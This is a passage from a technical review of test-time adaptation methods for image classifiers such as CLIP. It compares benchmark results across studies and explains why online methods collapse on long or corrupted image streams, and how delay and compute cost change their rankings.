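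- BATCLIP updates the normalization layers of both encoders and pulls the mean image embedding of each predicted class toward that class's text embedding. It scores 30.9%.

Methods that update normalization layers help CLIP little on natural shifts. Averaged over ImageNetV2, ImageNet-Sketch, ImageNet-A and ImageNet-R, one such method, DeYO, scores 57.9%, compared with 57.2% for the unadapted model and 60.9% for ZERO. Huang and colleagues attribute these methods' larger gains on corruptions to the way noise and blur change low-level image statistics, which normalization layers rescale. But the comparison on ImageNet-C is uneven, because these methods process images in batches of 64 and keep their updates from one batch to the next, whereas ZERO and TPT process one image at a time.

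The exact scores also depend on who runs the methods. *Panda* (Deng, Bao and colleagues, 2025) tested several of them with the same CLIP model. The table compares percent accuracy on ImageNet-C in four studies.

| Method | Huang and colleagues | Döbler and colleagues | Deng and colleagues | Kang and Guo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unadapted | 25.5 | 26.2 | 24.5 | 24.5 |
| ZERO | 23.0 | – | 24.6 | – |
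| Tent | 26.9 | 24.6 | 25.3 | 25.2 |
| SAR | 31.6 | 30.0 | 31.8 | 29.7 |
| DeYO | 35.0 | 28.7 | 29.0 | – |
| BATCLIP | 30.9 | – | 25.6 | 30.7 |

SAR gains between 3.8 and 7.3 points in all four studies. DeYO comes first only in TTABC, where it gains 9.5 points, compared with 2.5 and 4.5 elsewhere. BATCLIP's gain ranges from 1.1 to 6.2 points. The studies used different batch sizes and templates, and Döbler and colleagues let the model carry its changes from one corruption to the next. The ranking of DeYO, SAR and BATCLIP is therefore unsettled. The size of ZERO's loss is also unsettled, since Deng and colleagues found none.

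CLIP models with ResNet encoders do have batch statistics, but replacing them reduces accuracy. When Döbler and colleagues recomputed them on each test batch, the ResNet-50 version's average error over 17 datasets rose from 50.2% to 74.1%. They suggest this happens because CLIP was trained on large batches of very varied images, an explanation that fits Schneider and colleagues' results for large-scale pretraining.

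### Two scores near zero

Two methods collapse on ImageNet-C in TTABC. R-TPT scores 4.54% and BCA 3.93%, although both beat the unadapted model on ImageNet-R.

R-TPT is a variant of TPT that lowers the mean entropy of the confident views and then combines their predictions. It resets after each image, so errors can't accumulate. ZERO also combines predictions from the views and still reaches 23%, so this step does not explain the collapse either.

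The evaluation settings are a more likely cause. R-TPT is designed to resist adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly to provoke errors, and Huang and colleagues say its evaluation included such inputs. They don't break down its score by corruption. Another of their R-TPT results also conflicts with *The Illusion of Progress?*, which reports 36.6% with CLIP ViT-B/32 on ImageNet-A. Huang and colleagues report 18.7%, well below the unadapted model's 29.5%.

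BCA keeps running estimates of each class's typical embedding and of how often each class occurs. On the three kinds of noise, its accuracy is between 0.12% and 0.14%, compared with 0.1% for random guessing among 1,000 classes. Even on brightness changes, its accuracy falls from 55.6% to 23.0%.

The method works on ordinary ImageNet, so a general programming error is unlikely. It also loses 10 points on ImageNet-Sketch, which has about 51,000 images. With the ResNet-50 encoder, it gains 4.4 points on ImageNet-A, which has only 7,500 images, despite a starting accuracy of just 21.8%. The pattern fits a feedback loop in which, over a long enough stream, wrong predictions distort the class estimates and the distorted estimates cause more wrong predictions. One of BCA's two starting counts is 1, which may make this easier by giving early mistakes a lot of weight, but Huang and colleagues do not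 report a test with other values.

### What corruption does to CLIP's embeddings

Bao, Deng and He (2025) found in *Mint* that corruption makes CLIP's image embeddings more alike, both within and across classes. They measured the between-class variance, which is the average squared distance from each class's mean embedding to the overall mean. On CIFAR-100-C, this variance shrank as corruption became more severe. Its correlation with accuracy was 0.98 across clean images and all 75 corrupted conditions.

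Their explanation is that the encoder also represents the corruption, which leaves less room for the class because every embedding has length 1. In a simplified model with two classes, the between-class variance is

$$V = \frac{\lVert\mu\rVert^2}{\lVert\mu\rVert^2 + d_{\text{irr}} + s^2\left(\lVert\delta\rVert^2 + d_{\text{noise}}\right)}.$$

Here $\lVert\mu\rVert^2$ is the strength of the features that identify the class, and $d_{\text{irr}}$ is the strength of unrelated features such as the background. The corruption adds random noise of strength $d_{\text{noise}}$ and a shift $\delta$ common to all images, both scaled by the severity $s$. If the class features have strength 1, the unrelated features 3 and the two corruption terms together 4, the variance is 1/4 without corruption, 1/8 at $s=1$ and 1/20 at $s=2$.

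Mint adjusts the layer-normalization parameters to increase the between-class variance. It has no labels, so it groups images by predicted class, and it keeps running averages of the class means and gradients so that it can work with small batches. In Kang and Guo's tests, it raised accuracy on ImageNet-C from 24.5% to 32.4%, and on noise from 11.9% to 23.1%. They object that the corruption already biases the predicted classes. With the same published settings, Mint did worse than no adaptation on ImageNet-C for four of the seven models they tried.

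Deng and colleagues measured CLIP's bias toward assigning corrupted images to a few classes as the distance between its average class probabilities and the true class frequencies on CIFAR-10-C. Pooling confident augmented views reduced this distance for four corruptions and increased it for eleven. One reason they give is that selecting confident views can strengthen the corruption's influence, which supports the suspicion about ZERO's filter.

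However, the measure uses probabilities rather than predicted classes, so greater confidence can increase it even if the predictions stay the same. ZERO in fact raised accuracy on CIFAR-10-C from 59.0% to 63.2% in the same study.

Panda estimates the bias from images that show the corruption but no object. It cuts a batch of test images into patches, shuffles them across the batch and reassembles them into about one scrambled image for every ten originals. If $\bar n$ is the mean embedding of the scrambled images, $v_i$ the embedding of a test image and $t_c$ the text embedding of class $c$, the corrected score is

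$$(v_i - \beta\bar n)\cdot t_c = v_i\cdot t_c - \beta\,\bar n\cdot t_c.$$

The last term is the same for every image in the batch, so Panda lowers each class's score according to how well the class matches the corruption alone. For example, if scrambled noisy patches resemble "window screen" more than "lighthouse", Panda lowers the "window screen" score more than the "lighthouse" score.

On ImageNet-C, Panda alone raised accuracy from 24.5% to 26.2%. It also improved all nine adaptation methods that Deng and colleagues combined it with, by 0.6 to 2.9 points. ZERO went from 24.6% to 27.1%, and Tent from 25.3% to 28.2%. Their comparison with methods based on augmented views lists Panda at 28.2%, which matches the result for Panda combined with Tent, so part of Panda's lead there comes from Tent. Huang and colleagues found a larger gain from adding Panda to Tent, from 26.9% to 31.8%. Panda added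 less than 10% to the running time, but it needs a batch of images that share a corruption.

Kang and Guo connect the similar embeddings to the bias. If all embeddings lie close to one direction, the model assigns every image to the class whose text embedding is nearest to that direction. Lowering the entropy then makes the model more certain of that class. On the CIFAR-10-C corruptions where Tent collapsed, CLIP ViT-B/16 assigned 80% of the images to one of the ten classes on average, and its accuracy fell from 43.7% to 23.1%.

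They also prove a version of this argument, but their measurements are better evidence because the proof assumes conditions far from those they measured. It requires one class to lead every other by more than $2\varepsilon$ in cosine similarity, where $\varepsilon$ is the largest distance of any embedding from the shared direction. On CIFAR-10-C's Gaussian noise, the average cosine between two embeddings was 0.92, which implies a typical distance of about 0.29. The lead would therefore have to exceed 0.57, but a lead of 0.05 between two classes already makes CLIP 99% certain.

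CAMA changes Tent's objective so that one class can't easily take over. For a batch of $B$ images with predictions $p_i$ and average prediction $\bar p$, it raises

$$H(\bar p) - \frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B}H(p_i).$$

The first term rewards varied predictions across the batch, and the second rewards confident ones, as Tent does. MEMO lowers the entropy of its average prediction because it averages over views of one image, while CAMA averages over different images, whose predictions usually should not agree.

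A second part of the objective keeps the average prediction close to a reference distribution. CAMA estimates this reference from how the model ranks the classes in the first few batches, ignoring its probabilities. With average probabilities as the reference, accuracy on ImageNet-C was only 23.4%.

With the rank-based reference, CAMA reached 34.9%, compared with 32.4% for Mint and 30.7% for BATCLIP. It raised ImageNet-C accuracy for all seven models, by 8.4 to 13.4 points. Using the true class distribution as the reference gave almost the same accuracy as using the estimated one. This is a lenient test of the estimate, because all classes are equally common in these benchmarks and CAMA's formula smooths the estimate toward equal frequencies. Kang and Guo add a memory buffer when images from similar classes arrive together.

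CAMA's 34.9% nearly equals DeYO's score in TTABC, but Kang and Guo did not test DeYO. They also used only 5,000 of the 50,000 images, which gives an online method fewer batches to learn from, so the two scores are not enough to tell which method is better.

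## Adapting on a continuous stream: collapse and delay

A longer stream of images gives an online method more to learn from, but also more time to compound its own errors. In the worst case the model collapses and gives every image the same class. Prediction averaging cannot fail this way because it carries nothing from one image to the next, and neither can MEMO, which restores the original weights after each image. But both methods are slow on a stream because they run the model on many views of each image before they answer.

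### How a model comes to predict a single class

All images share the parameters that Tent updates, so an update that raises the score of class A on one image usually raises it on others too.

Suppose a model for two classes, A and B, adapts only a shift $b$ that it adds to every image's score. The model predicts A if the score $z$ is positive and B if it is negative, and the probability of A is $p = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. In each batch, two-thirds of the images start with a score of 1 and one-third with a score of −1. With a step size of 1, each gradient descent step on the average entropy adds the batch average of $z\,p(1-p)$ to $b$.

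The first update adds 0.066 to $b$ because the A predictions outnumber the B predictions. This moves the B images' scores closer to zero and weakens their opposing effect on $b$, so the next update is larger. After ten updates, $b$ is 0.99. The eleventh adds 0.139, which moves the B images' scores past zero, and from then on the model predicts A for every image.

This process does not depend on which predictions are correct. The collapse begins with an imbalance, because the two pushes would have canceled if half the images had started on each side. The imbalance can come from the order of classes in the stream or from a corruption that biases the model toward a few classes.

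A collapsed model also cannot easily recover, because once it is certain of A for every image, $p(1-p)$ is close to zero, and so is the gradient. *Adapt in the Wild*, which extends the 2023 paper that introduced SAR, shows this in a ResNet-50 with group normalization. When Tent adapted the network to the strongest Gaussian noise, the gradients grew sharply and then fell almost to zero, while the predictions converged on one class. With weaker noise (severity 3), the gradients stayed in a stable range and the network kept working.

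Another measurement gives an earlier warning. Let $p'$ be the model's prediction for the average of all the feature vectors in a batch, and $C$ the number of classes. The paper defines

$$I = \log C - H(p').$$

An average over many classes should not look like any one of them, so the model's prediction for it should not favor any class, and $I$ should be near zero. At severity 5, $I$ started higher than at severity 3 and grew at an increasing rate during early adaptation, before the predictions collapsed.

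### TPT without resets

Zhang and colleagues saw MEMO drift toward predicting the same label for every image in preliminary tests without resets. Huang and colleagues measured the same kind of failure in TPT, which normally restores its text prompt after each image. They let the prompt changes accumulate over the 7,500 images of ImageNet-A and recorded accuracy in windows of 500 images. The table shows accuracy, in percent, for seven of the 15 windows.

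| Method | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 10 | 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TPT without resets | 50.6 | 41.2 | 17.4 | 10.8 | 8.8 | 6.6 | 3.3 |
| Same, correct views only | 64.1 | 66.7 | 61.4 | 61.4 | 59.8 | 60.0 | 65.8 |
| Same, a fifth of these replaced by wrong views | 64.2 | 62.6 | 59.4 | 58.4 | 56.4 | 58.4 | 63.6 |
| Same, half replaced by wrong views | 29.4 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 1.6 | 1.2 | 4.0 | 2.6 |
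| HisTPT | 49.8 | 49.4 | 46.8 | 46.0 | 45.8 | 48.2 | 51.8 |

TPT without resets did about as well as usual in the first window, but its accuracy dropped below 10% in the fifth and ended at 3.3%, compared with 47.9% for the unadapted model on the whole set. Huang and colleagues also tried restoring the prompt at fixed intervals, and accuracy fell further with longer intervals.

The middle rows of the table show a test of whether accumulation alone is harmful. Huang and colleagues used the correct labels to pick the views that CLIP classified correctly, and ran the usual entropy step on those. Accuracy stayed around 60% or higher for the whole stream. The model also did not collapse when a fifth of the correct views were replaced by wrong ones, but it collapsed almost at once when half were. Updates can therefore accumulate safely if most of the views behind them are classified correctly. The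 high accuracies are not achievable in practice, because users don't have the correct labels and the selection itself reveals the correct class.

HisTPT, a variant of TPT that keeps a memory of earlier images and prompts, avoided the collapse but gained nothing from the stream. Its accuracy over the whole set was 47.8%, almost the same as the unadapted model's.

In contrast, Tent did not collapse on Guha Majumdar and Saha's stream of 256 batches from CIFAR-10-C. Their experiment had several advantages over the TPT experiment: ten classes instead of 200, updates based on 200 images at a time, and a model that was right on most of them. The stream may also have been too short to reveal a collapse, because a method can improve through several corruptions and then fail. In *Adapt in the Wild*, DeYO adapted the group-norm ResNet-50 to one corruption after another without resets. Its accuracy was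 41.9%, 47.8% and 46.1% on the three kinds of noise, then fell to 7.4% on defocus blur and 0.4% on glass blur, and stayed near zero for the rest of the stream.

### Conditions that cause collapse

Small batches and class-ordered streams harm networks with batch normalization even without a feedback loop, because they distort the batch statistics. With Tent, an ordinary ResNet-50 was 0.1% accurate when adapting on one image at a time and 2.1% accurate when all images of one class arrived before the next class, compared with 18.0% without adaptation.

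To study the feedback loop separately, *Adapt in the Wild* also tested two networks without batch normalization, a ResNet-50 with group normalization and a vision transformer with layer normalization. The table gives mean accuracy on ImageNet-C at severity 5. In the last stream, images arrive in class order and the methods adapt through all 15 corruptions without a reset. SAR² is the 2025 extension of SAR.

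| Network and stream | Unadapted | MEMO | Tent | SAR | SAR² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, shuffled batches of one corruption | 30.6 | – | 25.1 | – | – |
| ResNet-50, single images | 30.6 | 31.2 | 21.5 | 34.5 | 53.8 |
| ResNet-50, class order | 30.6 | 31.3 | 22.0 | 37.2 | 51.7 |
| ResNet-50, 15 corruptions mixed | 30.6 | 31.2 | 13.4 | 38.3 | 43.3 |
| ResNet-50, class order without resets | 30.6 | 31.3 | 0.4 | 27.4 | 49.3 |
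| Transformer, shuffled batches of one corruption | 29.9 | – | 47.9 | – | – |
| Transformer, single images | 29.9 | 39.1 | 47.7 | 56.3 | 67.4 |
| Transformer, class order | 29.9 | 39.1 | 47.3 | 58.0 | 64.6 |
| Transformer, 15 corruptions mixed | 29.9 | 39.1 | 16.5 | 57.1 | 61.2 |
| Transformer, class order without resets | 29.9 | 39.1 | 2.3 | 60.9 | 63.4 |

Batch size and class order matter much less for these two networks. Tent's accuracy on the transformer is almost the same with shuffled batches, single images or images sorted by class. On the ResNet-50, Tent reduces accuracy below that of the unadapted model even with shuffled batches of a single corruption, when none of the difficult conditions apply.

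The large drops occur on the mixed stream and the stream without resets. Both are much longer, because the methods adapt across all 15 corruptions instead of restarting for each one. The mixed stream has 750,000 images. These experiments therefore don't separate the effect of mixing corruptions from the effect of length.

Tent's effect also depends on the severity of the corruption. On the mixed stream, it raised the transformer's accuracy from 53.8% to 70.2% at severity 3 but lowered accuracy to 16.5% at severity 5. The ResNet-50 lost accuracy at both severities. Milder corruption leaves more correct predictions to learn from, which fits Huang and colleagues' results with selected views.

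The averages also hide failures on individual corruptions. On single images, the transformer adapted with Tent reached 42.2% accuracy on Gaussian noise and 43.3% on impulse noise but 1.0% on shot noise, so good results on two types of noise did not guarantee a good result on a third.

MEMO resets the model after each image, so its scores are nearly identical in every stream. They are also modest. On the ResNet-50, MEMO gains less than a point over the unadapted network, while SAR² gains 13 to 23 points by learning from earlier images.

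Whether an online method fails can also depend on its settings. In *On Pitfalls of Test-Time Adaptation*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2023) varied the learning rate and the number of gradient steps on CIFAR-10-C images with Gaussian noise. Poor choices lowered accuracy by up to 59.2% for Tent and 64.4% for SHOT, a method that makes individual predictions confident while keeping the predicted classes varied. With a small learning rate, taking more steps per batch raised SHOT's accuracy from 69.2% to 70.9%, but increasing the steps further lowered it to 68.4%.

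Zhao and colleagues then used the correct labels to stop adapting at the best step for each batch. This made the dependence between batches worse, because the model that best fits the current batch is not always a good starting point for the next. A user without labels has even less information for choosing when to stop.

The order of the images can matter even if no weights change. Huang and colleagues sorted the test images by CLIP's initial confidence and ran four methods that keep a memory of past images. On a dataset of food photographs, ECALP reached 87.3% when the easy images came first and 85.7% when the hard images came first. For the other three methods, the difference between the two orders on that dataset was less than half a point.

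### Resets, filters and flat regions

Resetting the model after every image prevents changes from accumulating, but it also discards everything the model has learned from earlier images. A less drastic rule resets the model only when collapse seems to have begun. SAR keeps a running average of the entropy it minimizes and restores the original parameters when this average becomes abnormally small, because a collapsed model gives high confidence to every prediction. This rule triggered only three resets across SAR's experiments, and none for SAR².

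SAR's main defenses act before that point. It uses the same entropy filter as EATA, which removes many of the images with large gradients. Some confident images also produce large gradients, and the filter can't remove these. For the images that remain, SAR computes the gradient at a slightly worse set of parameters:

$$\epsilon = \rho\,\frac{\nabla E(\theta)}{\lVert \nabla E(\theta)\rVert}, \qquad \text{with the update using } \nabla E(\theta+\epsilon).$$

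Here $E$ is the entropy, $\theta$ the normalization parameters and $\rho$ a small distance, set to 0.05. SAR moves the parameters in the direction that raises entropy fastest, measures the gradient there, and uses that gradient to update the original parameters. This favors flat regions, where entropy changes little if the parameters shift.

The next table adds these parts one at a time, using the transformer at severity 5. It shows mean accuracy in percent.

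| Method | Class order | 15 corruptions mixed | Single images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tent | 47.3 | 16.5 | 47.7 |
| With the entropy filter | 53.1 | 55.2 | 50.5 |
| With the filter and flat regions | 54.5 | 57.1 | 55.7 |
| With both and the emergency reset | 58.0 | 57.1 | 56.3 |

The filter accounts for most of the improvement, especially on the mixed stream. Limiting the size of the gradients would be a simpler defense, but the limit proved hard to choose. On images with shot noise, presented in class order, every limit strict enough to prevent collapse left almost no gain over the unadapted model.

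Filtering samples and seeking flat regions of the loss don't always prevent adaptation from reducing accuracy. On the ResNet-50 without resets, SAR ended at 27.4% accuracy, below the unadapted model's 30.6%, and its accuracy on fog varied between runs with a standard deviation of 19 points. EATA fell to 23.1% on the same stream.

SAR² therefore adds two penalties on the features, one to keep the measure $I$ low and one to discourage feature dimensions from duplicating one another. So that the penalties work with single images or class-ordered streams, SAR² applies them to a running average feature vector stored for each predicted class. In a separate test, taking six steps on these penalties before adaptation began raised Tent's accuracy on class-ordered images with Gaussian noise from 2.6% to 33.5%. The ResNet-50 scored 17.9% without adaptation. Whether Tent collapses thus depends partly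 on how biased the features are at the start.

### Averaging predictions to guide online updates

Averaging can also serve as a source of more reliable training signals for a model that keeps its changes. CoTTA, a method from 2022, uses predictions averaged over augmented copies as pseudo-labels, which take the place of the missing correct labels. It trains the model to match them and updates the weights through a moving average,

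$$\theta_{t+1} = \alpha\,\theta_t + (1-\alpha)\,\hat\theta_t,$$

where $\hat\theta_t$ are the weights after the latest training step. If $\alpha$ were 0.99, for example, a single bad step would move the weights only 1% of the way.

*Evaluation of Test-Time Adaptation Under Computational Time Constraints* compares CoTTA with other methods on ImageNet-C at severity 5, using an ordinary ResNet-50. Each method adapted to all 15 corruptions in sequence without resets, and the sequence was repeated in 11 orders. Mean error was 65.3% for CoTTA, 82.0% for the unadapted model and 84.6% for Tent, so Tent did worse than no adaptation. Tent's error also varied far more with the order, with a standard deviation of 16.0 points against 5.9 for CoTTA.

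CoTTA was therefore much more stable than Tent, but averaging over views may not be the reason, since CoTTA's slow weight updates could also explain it. EATA, which doesn't average over views, reached 56.4% in the same test. Its filter worked here but failed on the class-ordered stream above, where the network was also different.

A newer method separates the two ingredients better. Koziak and Guo (2026), in *Reliability-Guided Adaptive Ensembling for Robust Test-Time Adaptation*, add averaging to existing online methods such as Tent without changing their objectives. Their method, SAFER, works as follows:

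1. It makes four altered copies of each image and keeps the original as a fifth view. Each copy includes some blurring or another filter that removes fine detail.
2. It measures how well each view's features correlate with those of the other views across the batch.
3. It drops the view with the lowest correlation and averages the predictions of the rest, giving more weight to views that agree with the others.
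4. It answers with this average and gives it to Tent, which lowers its entropy.

SAFER is designed to defend against adversarial attacks, which can cause an online method to make wrong predictions and also to learn from the altered images. Koziak and Guo tested it on three datasets that include photographs, art and drawings, but not on corruption benchmarks.

On one of these collections, PACS, Tent's accuracy fell from 85.4% on clean images to 27.8% when every image was attacked. With SAFER, accuracy was 84.6% on clean images and 79.8% under attack. Plain averaging over the same views reached 76.8% under attack, and compressing each image as a JPEG before running Tent reached 75.8%. Most of the protection therefore seems to come from removing the fine detail that carries the attack, and weighting the views adds three percentage points.

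The paper also tests prediction averaging without adaptation on the paintings in PACS. Near the end of a fully attacked stream, accuracy was about 47% for averaging alone, 3.6% for Tent alone and 75.5% for the combination, Tent with SAFER. Some of the combination's lead over averaging may come from Tent's new batch statistics rather than from learning, since the unadapted model probably does not use them.

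However, SAFER lowered Tent's accuracy by about five points on unattacked art images from OfficeHome, another image collection. When the attacker knew about the random alterations and optimized against them, accuracy on the PACS paintings fell to between 13% and 18%, and stronger versions of the attack lowered it further.

### Time per image

Most of MEMO's running time comes from processing the views, not from the gradient step. For a ResNet-50, Zhang and colleagues report 0.025 seconds per image for single-point batch-norm adaptation, 0.77 for averaging over 64 views and 0.97 for MEMO. Leaving out the gradient step saves only about a fifth of the time. With four views, averaging takes 0.063 seconds and MEMO takes 0.104.

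With CLIP, the gradient step takes a larger share of the running time. Huang and colleagues measured 0.35 seconds per image for TPT on ImageNet-A, and 0.10 to 0.15 seconds for most methods without gradient steps. DiffTPT, which generates extra views with an image-generating model, took 21 seconds per image, or almost 44 hours for the whole set.

Batch methods need far less compute than any of these. In *Adapt in the Wild*, Tent processed 50,000 images in 110 seconds and SAR in 115, while MEMO took 55,980 seconds, or more than 15 hours. MEMO runs the model 65 times per image, compared with once for Tent.

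### When the images do not wait

Benchmarks usually let a method finish one batch before showing it the next, but a camera keeps producing images while the method runs. *Evaluation of Test-Time Adaptation Under Computational Time Constraints* proposes a test that accounts for this. New batches arrive as fast as the unadapted model can classify them, so a method that takes $k$ times as long adapts only on every $k$-th batch. The most recent version of the model classifies the batches in between. For MEMO, this is the original model, because MEMO resets after each image.

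The table shows percent error on ImageNet-C at severity 5 for an ordinary ResNet-50. In the first pair of columns, methods start over for each corruption. In the second pair, they adapt to all the corruptions in a row without resets, and the errors are averages over the same 11 orders as before.

| Method | Time relative to unadapted model | One corruption: stream waits | Does not wait | All in a row: stream waits | Does not wait |
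|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unadapted | 1 | 82.0 | 82.0 | – | – |
| Batch-norm adaptation | 1 | 66.7 | 66.7 | – | – |
| EATA | 3 | 52.0 | 55.6 | 56.4 | 57.7 |
| Tent | 3 | 57.3 | 61.6 | 84.6 | 65.6 |
| SHOT | 3 | 59.9 | 59.1 | 88.4 | 78.2 |
| SAR | 8 | 56.2 | 63.4 | 59.8 | 60.4 |
| MEMO | 54 | 76.3 | 81.9 | – | – |
| CoTTA | 103 | 61.5 | 68.0 | 65.3 | 69.3 |

MEMO adapts to only about one image in 54, and the unadapted model classifies the rest, so MEMO loses nearly all of its benefit and its error is just 0.1 points below the unadapted error. CoTTA falls behind batch-norm adaptation, a much simpler method. It adapts on only about eight of the 782 batches for each corruption, so most of its remaining gain probably comes from using new batch statistics.

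The order of the faster methods also changes. SAR has a lower error than Tent and SHOT when the stream waits, but a higher error when it doesn't. The paper's text also ranks SAR behind batch-norm adaptation, but SAR's published error is lower. How far SAR drops depends on its speed, which differs between studies. It takes more than twice as long as Tent here, but only 5% longer in *Adapt in the Wild*, where the filter removed three-quarters of the images before the slow part of the update.

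On the stream without resets, delay lowers Tent's error from 84.6% to 65.6%. With delay, Tent makes fewer updates, so it has fewer chances to reinforce its mistakes. Error changes little for EATA and SAR, which already skip unreliable images.

How much speed matters depends on how fast images arrive in the application. SAR ranks second of five methods when they arrive at an eighth of the original rate or slower, but fourth at half the original rate or faster. The test is also lenient in allowing a second copy of the model to classify images while the first adapts. In a stricter version with one copy, images that arrive during adaptation get a random guess. Tent's error then rises to 87.0% and SAR's to 92.6%, both worse than no adaptation, while batch-norm adaptation stays at 66.7%.

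The paper did not test prediction averaging, but Zhang and colleagues' timings allow a rough estimate of how it would perform. If MEMO with 64 views handles one image in 54, averaging over 64 views would handle about one in 43, so it would also have almost no effect. With four views, it could handle roughly one in four. Averaging is safe from collapse on any stream, but with many views it is useful only if the stream is slow or the hardware is much faster.
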